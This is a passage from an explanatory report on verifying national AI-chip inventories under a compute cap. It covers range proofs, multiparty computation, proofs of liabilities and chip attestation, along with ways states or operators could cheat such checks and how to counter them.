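4. The verifier checks that 3³ equals 2 × 18². Both wrap around to 4.

The random 7 hides the 9 in the answer. A state that didn't know the exponent could prepare a correct answer to only one of the 11 possible challenges, and in a real system its chance of guessing the challenge would be negligible. The verifier learns only that the state knows the exponent, because it could have written the whole exchange itself by choosing the challenge 2 and the answer 3 first, then working backwards to the opening number 2.

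The state can use this kind of forgery to prove that a digit is 0 or 1. It runs two exchanges at once, one for "the digit is 0" and one for "the digit is 1", and fakes the false one by working backwards. The two challenges must add up to a number that the verifier picks, so the state can choose one of them in advance but not both. The verifier can't tell which exchange was faked.

In practice the state generates the challenge itself by hashing its opening message, so that anyone can check the proof later. This step is easy to get wrong. In 2022 the security company Trail of Bits found several programs that left the commitment out of the hash, which let a dishonest prover forge proofs. The mistake came from the original paper on Bulletproofs, the best-known type of range proof.

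### Size and speed

Proofs that handle each binary digit separately are long. According to *A Survey on Zero Knowledge Range Proofs and Applications* (2019), an early system needed about 5 kilobytes to cover two 32-digit numbers. Bulletproofs, which Benedikt Bünz and colleagues introduced in 2017, cover all the digits with one short proof. A Bulletproof is about 674 bytes for one 64-digit number and 738 bytes for two, and each further doubling of the count of numbers adds only 64 bytes.

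Newer versions are smaller still. The cryptocurrency Monero hides payment amounts with Bulletproofs+, and each proof is 96 bytes shorter than a Bulletproof, according to Monero (2020). Blockstream's *Bulletproofs++* reports a proof size of 416 bytes for one 64-digit number and a checking time equal to that of 20 digital signatures. Poelstra's *Bulletproofs* gives a time of less than 100 microseconds to check an ordinary signature, so checking the proof would take less than 2 milliseconds. According to Blockstream, an original Bulletproof takes about four times as long to check.

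Bulletproofs suit rival governments because they need no trusted setup. Many of the general-purpose proofs known as SNARKs do need one, and it produces secret numbers that would let anyone who kept them forge proofs. Stanford University's *Bulletproofs* notes that SNARKs are quicker to check, but a few extra milliseconds don't matter to a verifier that checks one declaration every 90 days.

A state could also use a SNARK to prove that its total is under the cap while publishing only the root of a Merkle tree of its inventory, rather than a commitment for each entry. *CoSMeTIC* (Shahid, Ramanan and colleagues, 2026) uses SNARKs in a similar way to prove statistics about patient records committed to in a Merkle tree, and each patient can check whether a study used their data.

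### What the verifier learns in the example

The example country would publish five commitments and one combined proof that none of the five capacities, nor the unused allowance of 200,000 H100e, is negative. The number of values in a combined Bulletproof must be a power of two, so the state would add two extra values, both zero, to bring the six to eight. The proof would take about 866 bytes and the commitments another 160. An ordinary computer could check everything in under a tenth of a second.

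The verifier would learn that:

- the inventory has five entries
- no entry is negative
- the entries add up to at most 1,200,000 H100e
- the state can't later open an entry to a different figure.

The state could add empty entries, as in a Merkle tree, to hide the number of operators. The verifier wouldn't learn the total, how close it is to the cap, or which operator is the largest.

Rivals would learn less from this proof than from a published total. B could subtract its own 250,000 H100e only from the cap, not from the total, so its upper limit for A's capacity would rise from 750,000 to 950,000, nearly twice the true figure.

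The verifier can no longer watch the total rise towards the cap. The state could restore some of this visibility with another proof. Dividing this quarter's combined commitment by last quarter's gives a commitment to the growth in the total, and the state could prove that this growth was below, say, 100,000 H100e. But every extra proof narrows the range of possible figures, just as repeated questions to a custodian do.

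Neither the proof nor the commitments it relies on can show that the sealed figures are true or complete. The host state also has to know all five rows to make the proof, unless the operators use a method that lets them build it together.

### Proofs of liabilities at cryptocurrency exchanges

Cryptocurrency exchanges have tried something similar to show that they could repay all the customers whose coins they hold. An exchange can show which coins it controls, but it also has to prove how much it owes without publishing every customer's balance. The proof of how much it owes is called a proof of liabilities.

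The idea gained attention after the exchange Mt. Gox lost hundreds of thousands of its customers' bitcoins and collapsed in 2014. The programmer Gregory Maxwell proposed a Merkle tree in which every branch also carries the sum of the balances below it. An exchange publishes the root with the total and gives each customer the hashes and sums needed to check that the total includes their balance.

The original version had a serious flaw, which researchers described in 2019. Each hash covered the sum of two balances but not the balances themselves. If two customers had 5 coins and 3 coins, a dishonest exchange could record a sum of 5 instead of 8. It would tell the first customer that the other had 0, and the second that the other had 2. Both customers' checks would succeed, and the exchange would hide 3 coins of debt. Including each balance separately in the hash fixes the problem. A compute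 declaration with regional subtotals would need the same precaution.

The tree also showed customers some of their neighbours' balances. Provisions, a 2015 design by Gaby Dagher and colleagues, replaced the balances with Pedersen commitments and range proofs, so an exchange could prove it was solvent without revealing even its total debts. *FORT* (2022) notes that Bulletproofs have since made such proofs shorter.

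The collapse of the exchange FTX in November 2022 showed why negative entries matter. FTX had let its sister company, Alameda Research, run up a negative balance of billions of dollars, which Alameda covered with customers' money. FTX never published a proof of liabilities, but one without range proofs would have let it include Alameda's negative balance and understate its debts to customers by billions of dollars.

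Several large exchanges began publishing proofs after FTX failed. Binance, the largest, started with a Merkle tree and in February 2023 added SNARKs that rule out negative net balances. These proofs still don't show that an exchange is sound, because it may owe money to lenders who aren't in the tree or borrow coins for the day of the check. In December 2022 the accounting firm Mazars stopped producing reports on reserves for cryptocurrency companies, citing concerns about how the public understood them. In March 2023 the US audit regulator warned investors that such reports are not audits.

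Proofs of liabilities also depend on customers to notice omissions. If 1% of customers check and the exchange leaves out 500 at random, the chance that at least one of them notices is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. Customers have a reason to complain because they could lose their money. An operator left out of a compute declaration would have reason to stay quiet, since it would escape inspections and help its country stay under the cap. Inspectors therefore can't rely on operators to report omissions.

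A flaw in the proof system itself could also go unnoticed. In 2018 a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash, a cryptocurrency that hides payment amounts, found an error that would have let someone create unlimited coins. The company fixed it and saw no evidence that anyone had exploited it, but the hidden amounts made exploitation hard to rule out. A compute agreement could limit the damage from such a flaw by having inspectors open some entries and count the chips.

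### Why proving how a model was trained costs far more

Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle also show how a developer trained an AI model, for example that the training used no more than an agreed amount of compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware and places cryptographic proof of training among the least mature. Ansari expects these mechanisms to need 18 months to 4 years of research, then another 4 years to come into wide enough use.

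Such a proof is difficult because it has to cover so much computation. Kaizen, a research system from 2024, needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters. The largest AI models have many thousands of times as many parameters and go through a very large number of steps. D's southern site could train a model like DeepSeek-R1 in about a day. Even if the proof took only 1,000 times as much computing as the training, the site would need nearly three years to prove that it had trained the model correctly.

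An inventory is a short list, and the only calculation is adding up its entries. Even for 1,024 sites, a combined Bulletproof would be about 1.3 kilobytes, and a computer could check it in roughly eight seconds. A state could therefore use range proofs for its inventory long before anyone can prove how a large model was trained.

### If someone solves discrete logarithms

Pedersen commitments and Bulletproofs rely on discrete logarithms to stop the state from cheating, but not to keep its figures secret. If someone learned to calculate discrete logarithms quickly, the guarantees would fare very differently:

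| Guarantee | After a break |
|---|---|
| Pedersen commitments keep the figures secret | Survives |
| Range proofs reveal nothing else | Survives |
| The state can't change a sealed figure | Fails |
| A range proof shows that a statement is true | Fails for new proofs |
| Nobody can forge the state's elliptic-curve signature | Fails |
| Files stay secret if their keys were exchanged with elliptic curves | Fails, even for old copies |

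No commitment can guarantee both that the state's figure stays secret and that the state can't change it later if either side has unlimited computing power. If the commitment could contain any value, a state with enough computing power can open it to a false one, and if it fits only one value, an outsider with enough computing power can find it. Pedersen commitments keep the value secret even against unlimited computing power. This suits commercial data because a leak can't be undone, whereas a state can make new commitments before it becomes feasible to open the old ones to false values.

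The state can also protect old entries against later changes by sealing each figure and its blinding value in a hashed record when it makes the declaration. In the small example, a state that later found the exponent could replace 5 and 4 with 2 and 3, but the hash would match only the original pair. The figures' secrecy would then also depend on the hash, so the record needs a long blinding value of its own.

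Old range proofs remain convincing only if the state couldn't solve discrete logarithms when it made them. This is harder to assume about a government than about a cryptocurrency user, because governments employ some of the best codebreakers and keep their discoveries secret.

### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They didn't name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

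The available clues point to the elliptic curves that most Bulletproofs use. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had told operators of sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda noticed that the NSA's list of algorithms to look for included nearly all elliptic curves except two larger ones, but not RSA, another common system. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), he concludes that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Google then announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities whose keys use P-256, a 256-bit curve. Martin (2026), in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate*, points out that Google didn't explain why it had singled out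 that curve.

The size of the weakness isn't public. *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026) reports speculation that breaking a 256-bit curve takes about 2⁸⁵ steps instead of 2¹²⁸. Cook estimates that an attack of that length would cost between $10 million and $1 billion.

If that is right, forgery might be worth the price. Once a state had found the exponent linking *g* and *h*, it could forge any proof that used the same two numbers. Exceeding its cap by 50,000 H100e would have meant buying about $1.55 billion of extra chips at 2025 prices. The parties could make an attack harder by choosing a new *g* and *h* at random for each declaration and requiring the proofs within hours. They could also use a 384-bit curve, so that the rumoured attack would again take 2¹²⁸ steps, but the proofs would be about 50% larger. A large quantum computer would break that curve too, so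 this is only a temporary solution.

Post-quantum range proofs already exist, based on hash functions or on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. They usually take up several kilobytes to a few hundred kilobytes. That size is a serious problem for a cryptocurrency that has to store millions of payments, but not for a state that publishes one declaration every 90 days.

Lattice cryptography also suffered a setback in November 2026, when Anthropic published a quantum attack on module lattices, the type used in the main post-quantum standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, finds that the attack is far too slow to threaten those standards at present, but CIRG expects improvements. Anthropic found no better attack on lattices without module structure. CIRG recommends combining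 schemes based on different mathematics and designing systems so that any one scheme can be replaced quickly. A compute agreement could require both a Bulletproof and a hash-based proof of the same statement, just as it could require two hash functions.

Encrypted copies of the inventory are the greater danger to secrecy. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces an NSA warning that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later. If a state sends its inventory to a custodian today over a connection secured only by a 256-bit elliptic curve, a foreign government could record the transmission and decrypt it years from now. A published Pedersen commitment does not carry this risk as long as its blinding value stays secret.

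Some of the data will lose their value before then. D's chip counts from 2026 will be of little use to a rival in 2046, when the chips will be scrap. Addresses and tenants' names could stay sensitive for much longer, especially at sites that serve armed forces. States should therefore deliver those records by hand, or use post-quantum encryption from the start.

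## How can a total be computed when nobody may see the inputs?

A zero-knowledge proof can hide the five operators' capacities from the verifier, but whoever makes the proof normally has to know them all. In the example country, that would be the government, which some operators may not trust. States face a similar problem if several want to know their combined capacity but none will show its figure to the others.

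Secure multiparty computation (MPC) lets several organisations calculate a result from data that none of them can read. Each operator splits its figure into random-looking pieces, called shares, and sends them to different organisations, called computing parties. The computing parties follow an agreed procedure and reveal only the result.

### Adding three secret numbers

Suppose C, D and E want to know their total capacity without telling anyone their own. They count in thousands of H100e, and all arithmetic wraps around at 1,000, so only the last three digits matter. C has 150. It picks two random numbers, 412 and 905, and a third that brings the sum to 150 after wrapping. The third number is 833, because 412 + 905 + 833 = 2,150. D and E do the same, and each operator sends one share to each computing party:

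| Operator | Capacity (thousand H100e) | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| C | 150 | 412 | 905 | 833 |
| D | 70 | 288 | 641 | 141 |
| E | 30 | 754 | 96 | 180 |
| Sum after wrapping | 250 | 454 | 642 | 154 |

Each computing party adds up its own column and announces only the sum. The three sums come to 1,250, which wraps around to 250, the correct total.

This method is called additive secret sharing. If parties 1 and 2 pool their shares of C's capacity, 412 and 905, the missing share could still be anything from 0 to 999, and each possibility gives a different capacity for C. Only all three parties together could recover the figure, whereas under threshold secret sharing any two of three holders could open the custodian's file.

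The arithmetic has to wrap around at a number larger than any possible total. If all five operators took part, their total of 1,000 would wrap around to 0. Real systems use much larger numbers. *ORQ* (Baum and Buxbaum, 2025) describes a system that normally wraps around at 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion.

MPC doesn't hide what people can infer from the result. If only two states contribute to a total, each could subtract its own figure to find the other's, as with a published total. A joint total therefore makes sense only for three or more states. Two states could still use MPC to get a yes-or-no answer, such as whether their combined capacity is below a limit.

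### Comparing a hidden total with the cap

To keep the total secret as well, the computing parties don't announce their sums. They treat the sums, 454, 642 and 154, as shares of the total and use those shares to compare it with the cap.

Baum and Buxbaum illustrate the comparison with the numbers 7 and 5, which are 0111 and 0101 in binary. The first digit from the left that differs is the third, and 7 is larger because it has a 1 there. The computing parties follow the same steps with every digit split into shares. They get shares of a single digit, which is 1 if the total exceeds the cap and 0 if it doesn't, and they reveal only that digit.

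All of these steps come down to addition and multiplication. Each party can add shares by itself, but multiplying shares separately doesn't produce shares of the product. Donald Beaver published a solution in 1991. The parties prepare shares of two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and of their product, *c*. To multiply the secrets *x* and *y*, they reveal only *x* + *a* and *y* + *b*, which look random, and then use the formula:

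*xy* = (*x* + *a*) × *y* − *a* × (*y* + *b*) + *c*

If *x* is 3, *y* is 4, *a* is 5 and *b* is 6, this gives 8 × 4 − 5 × 10 + 30 = 12. The sums in brackets are public, so each multiplication on the right involves only one secret number, and each party can do its part with its own shares. The parties need a new *a* and *b* for each multiplication of secrets, because reusing them would leak information about the secrets.

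### Real uses

Organisations have used MPC on confidential data for almost two decades:

| Use | Date | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish sugar-beet auction | January 2008 | 1,229 bidders | About 25,000 tons of production rights changed hands |
| Estonian study of working students | 2015 | 10.5 million tax records and 623,000 education records | Computing students on bachelor's courses worked no more than others |
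| Boston wage-gap study | 2025 (latest round) | 101 employers and 125,000 employee records | Women earned 12 cents less per dollar than men, compared with 21 cents less in 2023 |

The Danish auction let farmers trade the right to grow sugar beets after the European Union cut its support for the crop. Danisco, the only company in Denmark that processed the beets, could have learned about farmers' finances from their bids and used this when renegotiating their contracts. Danisco, the growers' association and a research project therefore each ran one of three servers. In *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live?*, Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues explain that the organisers didn't hire a consultancy as auctioneer because it would have been very expensive, and Danisco and the growers would still have had to agree on how it should protect the bids.

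Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage Gaps* explains the simple form of additive sharing used in the Boston study. Each employer adds huge random numbers to its pay totals, then sends the disguised totals to the university and the random numbers to an independent third party. The third party adds up the random numbers from all employers and gives the university only the sums. The university subtracts these sums from the combined disguised totals to get the true combined pay. Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) reports the study's results. Employers take part in the study voluntarily, but a 2024 law requires larger employers across Massachusetts to submit pay data through the university's system.

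In Estonia, tax secrecy rules prevented researchers from linking tax and education records in the usual way. *Students and Taxes* (Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues, 2016) describes an alternative in which two government bodies and the technology company Cybernetica ran the servers. Preparing the data took about 385 hours. The data protection authority decided that the study processed no personal data and so didn't need its permission. A similar ruling could help operators in China, where the law restricts exports of important data, although the three organisations that ran the Estonian servers were all in one country.

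Two other possible uses are closer to a compute declaration, because competitors would pool secrets about their own businesses. Banks could use MPC to measure the risks they jointly pose to the financial system, as the economist Andrew Lo and two colleagues proposed in 2012. Bogdanov and colleagues also mention a prototype for comparing financial performance, which its developers tested with banks on 2,500 records. Satellite operators could use MPC to check whether two satellites might collide without revealing their exact orbits. Researchers at RAND suggested this in 2014, and others have since built prototypes. Neither idea appears to have come into routine use.

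The completed projects show that MPC can handle far more data than a national list of operators would contain, but they are much weaker evidence that rival states could rely on it. The Danish organisers didn't seriously suspect one another of sabotage, and the Estonian hosts signed a contract not to collude. Rival states would have to expect both sabotage and collusion, and no ordinary court could enforce such a contract between them.

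### Who must be honest

Boston University's Mayank Varia explains MPC by imagining ten people in a circle who want to know their average salary. The first adds a secret random number to their salary and whispers the result to the next person, who adds their own salary and passes the new sum on. When the sum comes back, the first person subtracts the random number and divides by ten. But a person's two neighbours can work out that person's salary by comparing the sum one of them passed on with the sum the other heard.

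Every MPC system therefore assumes a limit on how many computing parties collude. It also assumes either that all parties follow the procedure, even if they try to learn secrets from the messages they receive, or that some may send false messages. Faisal, Lanz and colleagues (2026), in *CRYPTDough*, tested systems with different assumptions on a network with a 20-millisecond round trip:

| System | Computing parties | Who may be dishonest | May they break the rules? | Comparisons per second |
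|---|---|---|---|---:|
| ABY | 2 | Either one | No | 4,000,000 |
| ABY3 | 3 | Any one | No | 7,000,000 |
| Fantastic Four | 4 | Any one | Yes | 3,100,000 |
| SPDZ2k | 2 or more | All but one | Yes | 72,000 |

These speeds are for very large batches, and those for ABY and SPDZ2k leave out the time to prepare the random numbers. Even so, the slowest system is fast enough for a declaration that needs one comparison every 90 days. The time for a single comparison depends mostly on how many rounds of messages the parties exchange. The fastest method that Bogetoft and colleagues describe needs fewer than ten. At a quarter of a second per round between Washington and Beijing, the comparison would take less than three seconds, although protection against cheating would add to that.

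Rival states would probably prefer the security assumptions of SPDZ2k to those of ABY3. Suppose the United States, China and a neutral body each ran a server with ABY3. If the neutral body secretly sided with either country, the two could read everything. With SPDZ2k, each country's secrets would be safe as long as its own server was honest. Operators who distrust their government could protect themselves the same way by running their own server. Renting servers from three cloud companies would be a weaker safeguard, because one government could force all three to hand over their shares if they were in its territory.

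No system of this kind can force a party to finish. When an honest party detects cheating, it stops the computation to protect the data. A state that had exceeded its cap could therefore deliberately cause a fault each time and claim it was technical, or see the answer first and disconnect before the others saw it. An agreement would need a penalty for repeated failures, as it would for refusing to open a sealed entry.

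The parties also have to trust the software. In Estonia, Cybernetica wrote the programs, ran one of the servers and supplied most of the finished software to the other two hosts. The finance ministry's IT centre reviewed the code but lacked the expertise to assess the cryptography, so it relied on published peer review. Published methods can still be flawed. Researchers recently found an attack on the Fantastic Four method, and Baum and Buxbaum had to repair their system, although Faisal and colleagues believe theirs was not vulnerable. A state that discovered such a flaw might keep it secret and use it, so rival states should write their own software from a common specification and have their own experts examine the method.

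### Current speeds

The Estonian study would probably run much faster today. Baum and Buxbaum's system can sort about 537 million records in less than two hours while guarding against cheating by one of four parties. Sorting is the main step in finding duplicates or privately matching two lists, and 537 million is many times the number of AI chips in the world. Boston University's *From Data to Policy* (2025) reports that the same system runs the statistical analysis for the Massachusetts wage data.

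Distance slows these systems down, but not by enough to rule them out. When Baum and Buxbaum placed servers in up to four US regions, their test queries took up to 2.4 times as long as on a simulated network with shorter delays. Stronger security can add more time than distance does. On Faisal and colleagues' slower network, a medical analysis of X-rays, patient records and blood-oxygen readings took less than 5 minutes with security that assumed the parties would follow the rules, but just over an hour with security against cheating by all but one of them.

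### Limiting repeated answers

Repeated yes-or-no questions can reveal an exact figure, as they can with a custodian, because each answer halves the range of possible values. A verifier that could keep changing the cap would need only 21 answers to determine any total below 2²¹ (2,097,152).

The Danish auction deliberately used this method. Its servers needed about 12 comparisons to find the price, out of 4,000 possible prices, at which supply matched demand. The method was harmless here because the price was going to be public anyway.

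If the output is a total instead of a yes or no, the verifier could work out operator D's figure in two runs by requesting one total with D and one without, then subtracting. An agreement should therefore fix the cap, the list of operators and the number of runs, and each computing party should refuse any other request. In Denmark, a representative of each of the three organisations had to insert a USB stick and enter a password before the computation could start.

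Software can enforce some of these limits. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which data holders can choose to approve each request themselves, or to take part only if at least 100 others do. The paper tests the system by calculating health statistics for 1,000 participants. In a country with five operators, a minimum of 100 would block every calculation, so approval of each request matters more.

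### Checking the inputs

MPC calculates correctly from whatever figures people enter, even false ones. D could enter 20,000 H100e instead of 70,000, and nobody would see the false figure. Bogetoft and colleagues thought bidders were unlikely to cheat, because they wanted the auction to work and would have had to write their own bidding program to cheat. An operator with chips to hide has a stronger motive to cheat.

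The operators can make such a lie detectable by committing to their figures first. Each publishes a Pedersen commitment, which lets the verifier add numbers without seeing them, and then splits its capacity and its blinding value into shares. The computing parties reveal the total capacity and the total blinding value, and the verifier checks these against the product of the commitments. The check fails if D committed to 70,000 but entered 20,000, but if D also committed to 20,000, only a physical count can expose the lie.

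This check reveals the total. If the parties want to learn only whether the total is below the cap, they can either compare the inputs with the commitments inside the secret computation, which takes longer, or jointly produce a range proof. The original Bulletproofs paper describes how several people can build one proof about their own numbers without showing them to one another. But nobody knows the unused part of the cap, so the parties would have to build that part of the proof from shares.

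Honest mistakes are also harder to notice when nobody can see the data. In the Estonian study, a program handled missing values wrongly and counted most students as having no income. Correcting this took about six days of computing time, then over eight more because an analyst ran the old version again. Another mistake mislabelled whether students had graduated, but the graphs looked plausible, and the analysts noticed it too late to redo them all before the hosts shut the system down. An operator that entered its number of chips instead of its capacity in H100e could likewise distort a national total without anyone noticing. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest publishing some harmless totals as a check, although each one would give rivals a little more information.

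### Choosing between a custodian, a proof and a joint computation

The simplest adequate method depends mainly on who may see all the figures:

| Situation | Simplest adequate choice |
|---|---|
| Both sides trust one body with everything and expect to have new questions later | Custodian |
| The government may see every figure, the verifier may not, and the question is fixed | Proof |
| Operators won't show their figures to any single body | Joint computation |
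| Three or more states want to know only their combined capacity | Joint computation |

A custodian can notice an implausible figure and ask the operator about it, which makes it the best choice for investigating disputes. However, a single leak from the custodian can expose every operator's figures.

A proof needs no servers in other organisations, and anyone can check it later. The result of a joint computation convinces only people who trust at least some of the computing parties, unless those parties also produce a proof. To enforce a national cap at home, the government will usually need the operators' figures anyway, so a proof will often be enough.

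A country could also combine the two methods. If only C, D and E distrusted the government, they could use MPC to calculate their joint total of 250,000 H100e and report it to the government along with the sum of their blinding values. Each would publish its own commitment, with a range proof that the hidden figure wasn't negative. The government could then add the figures for A and B and prove that the country was under its cap, without knowing how much C, D or E had individually.

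## What ties a cryptographic declaration to real chips?

Every commitment and range proof would still pass if the state had invented the chips. To tie an entry to a real chip, the state has to include a hard-to-copy identifier that inspectors can compare with the chip itself.

Inspectors can pick an entry in the declaration and ask to see the chip. This can catch an operator that lists chips it doesn't have, or that has moved listed chips to a secret site. They can also pick a chip in a server hall and ask for its entry, which can catch an operator that has left chips out. The second check matters more because a state under a cap gains most from leaving chips out. If operator B declared only 200,000 of 250,000 identical chips, an inspector who tested 20 at random in its halls would have a 99% chance of finding at least one without an entry. This check can't find chips at a site that the state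 never listed.

### Serial numbers, tags and seals

A serial number is the simplest identifier and the easiest to fake. An operator can copy a printed label. Many chips also report a serial number electronically, but the operator controls the software that displays it. Companies used to have employees watch a production run and follow the sealed crates to their destination, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. That is expensive, and hard to do for millions of chips.

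A better tag contains a random pattern that nobody, including its maker, can reproduce. Towards the end of the Cold War, Sandia National Laboratories in the United States developed one for counting missiles. An inspector would fix a patch of clear plastic containing tiny, randomly arranged reflective crystals to the missile and photograph it under lights from several angles. On the next visit, the inspector would repeat the photographs and compare them with the originals.

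A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that turns tiny, random manufacturing differences between chips into an identifier. Suppose a PUF reads 256 memory cells, each of which tends to settle at either 0 or 1 when the power comes on. Two readings of the same chip might differ in 15 cells because of electrical noise, while readings of two different chips would differ in about 128. An inspector who accepts any reading that differs from the record in fewer than 64 cells will almost never confuse two chips. Many designs use the cell values to recreate a secret key each time the chip starts, so a thief can't read the key from storage while the power is off. Researchers have copied or predicted some PUFs, despite the name.

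Tamper-evident seals protect the container instead of the chip. Nuclear inspectors use one that loops optical fibre around a container and shows a unique pattern of light at the fibre's ends. A seal on a server cabinet could show whether anyone had opened the cabinet since the last inspection. But a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested more than 200 types of seal and found ways to defeat all of them, often within minutes.

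Data centres also have to open their cabinets often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faulty GPUs interrupted training 148 times in 54 days. At that rate, operator D's 40,000 chips would have about seven faults a day, and each repair might break a seal. Seals are more useful for chips still in their crates, which can't respond to an electronic check because they have no power. Many chips may be in crates at any time, waiting for a building or a power connection.

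### An attestation exchange

Inspectors can check a working chip electronically if it has a built-in key pair. The chip signs messages with the private key, which it never releases, and anyone can check the signatures with the public key. The manufacturer signs a certificate confirming that the public key belongs to a genuine chip of a certain model. In its declaration, the state would include a hash of the public key in the chip's sealed entry.

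Suppose an inspector at D's southern site points to a chip:

1. The inspector generates a new random number, called the challenge, and sends it to the chip.
2. The chip signs the challenge, usually together with a description of its firmware, the software that controls it at the lowest level.
3. D's server returns the signature and the certificate.
4. The inspector checks the signature with the public key in the certificate. Because the challenge is new, D can't have recorded the response earlier.
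5. The inspector follows the certificate back to the manufacturer, often through one or two intermediate certificates, and checks that the manufacturer hasn't withdrawn any of them.
6. The state opens the chip's entry, and the inspector checks that it contains the hash of the same public key.

If every step succeeds, the inspector knows that a device with a certified key responded after the challenge went out. The exchange doesn't show where the device is, who owns it or how many other chips are in the hall.

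Computers can run these checks much faster than people can read labels, so a verifier can check large samples. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate that if 0.1% of the records of a data centre's traffic are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. Of D's 40,000 chips, 0.1% would be only 40.

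Chips from AMD, Intel and Nvidia already have many of the necessary features, according to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a paper from a Washington think tank. How much a foreign verifier could use differs between makers:

| Maker | Chips | What a verifier could use |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | H100 and later data-centre GPUs | A unique 384-bit key in each chip, with certificates and a checking service from Nvidia |
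| Google | TPUs | Security chips called Titan that identify the servers, with certificates that Google controls |
| AMD | Recent Instinct GPUs | Hardware attestation, which AMD advertises for its MI350 series |
| Huawei | Ascend | Published research designs, but no well-documented service for outsiders |

Older chips are harder to check. Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020, predates the attestation system in the H100, so inspectors might have to rely on tags and labels.

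### Proving that a chip is on the list without showing which entry

In step 6 of the exchange, the inspector sees an entry, and the certificate also reveals the chip's public key. Nvidia may know which customer bought the chip with that key, so a US verifier with access to Nvidia's records could trace the sale. Replacing serial numbers with random identifiers wouldn't prevent this, because the public key uniquely identifies the chip.

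A zero-knowledge proof avoids both leaks. D's server keeps the signature and certificate to itself and proves to the inspector that:

- a chip signed this challenge
- the manufacturer certified the chip's key
- the key is in one of the entries under the published Merkle root.

The inspector learns that the chip is on the list but doesn't see its key or its entry. An ordinary computer can produce the proof, so the method should work with chips that already exist. In 2025 Google released software that does something similar for identity cards. A phone can prove that a government signed the card stored on it and that the holder is over 18, without showing the card.

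Hiding the entry would let D cheat remote checks by using a single genuine chip to respond 40,000 times. To prevent this, the state can put a secret random number in each sealed entry. With every response, D would publish a hash of that number combined with the inspection date, and prove that it had calculated the hash correctly. If D used one entry twice in the same inspection, the same hash would appear twice. The hashes would change at the next inspection, so the verifier couldn't follow a chip from one quarter to the next.

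The state could still list one chip under two entries with different secret numbers, so it has to prove that no key appears twice in the inventory. It can do this by sorting the entries by key and proving that each key is larger than the one before.

The protection is weak if few chips could have produced the response. If the proof identifies the chip's model and only D's southern site has that model, the verifier learns which site the chip is at. If every chip in the country responds, the verifier can count the chips by counting the hashes, so a state that wants to hide its total should allow only a sample of chips to be tested.

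### How an operator could fool the check

A chip at one site could respond on behalf of another site. If D's southern hall were short of chips, D could forward the inspector's challenges to its northern site, 300 km away. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so the round trip would add at least 3 milliseconds. The inspector might not notice the delay, because the chip may take longer than that to sign and the signing time can vary. Disconnecting the server from every outside network during the test is a simpler precaution than timing the responses.

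An operator that extracted a chip's private key could move the real chip to a secret site and leave an ordinary computer in the declared hall to sign in its place. The list would contain the key only once, so a search for duplicates wouldn't reveal the swap. An inspector who opened the cabinet might see that the chip was missing, which is why remote checks can't replace visits. The theft of a manufacturer's signing key would be worse, because the thief could certify any number of chips that don't exist.

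Researchers have broken some attestation systems, including ones on widely used server processors, and produced false statements that passed the normal checks. Several of these attacks required physical access. CNAS notes that commercial security features generally aren't designed to resist a well-resourced attacker with that access. They usually protect a chip's owner from outsiders, but under a compute declaration the owner may be the attacker and can work on the chip in private for months.

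Keys fixed in a chip at the factory are also hard to replace. If a quantum computer broke Nvidia's 384-bit keys, chips that can't switch to post-quantum signatures would lose their value as evidence, although they might still be in use.

Honest operators will fail some checks. If 0.1% of D's chips fail to respond because of faults, a full check of the southern and northern sites will produce 40 failures. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 MIRI working paper by Cankaya, calls this the attribution problem: if a cheat can blame every failure on a malfunction, the checks deter nobody, but if the verifier treats every malfunction as cheating, the agreement will collapse. The paper calls for an agreed series of steps that ends in a finding of either error or malice. For an inventory, the verifier could repeat the challenge, then inspect the chip, then have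 a neutral laboratory examine it.

### A manufacturer that only one side trusts

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the company that certified the key. For the United States and China, the main doubts depend on who made the chips:

| Declaration | The verifier's main doubt | The host state's main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The US declares Nvidia chips to China | Washington could order Nvidia to certify false identities | Whether China would misuse the data |
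| China declares Nvidia chips to the US | The owner could have tampered with the chips | Nvidia could have built in a hidden function |
| China declares Huawei chips to the US | Beijing could order Huawei to certify false identities | Whether the US would misuse the data |

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors (hidden ways to access or control a device) in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and no public evidence has shown that they do.

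The US government has given China other reasons for suspicion. US authorities have secretly put location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips that were under investigation for smuggling, according to Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*. These trackers aren't evidence of a function built into every chip. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, also mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards.

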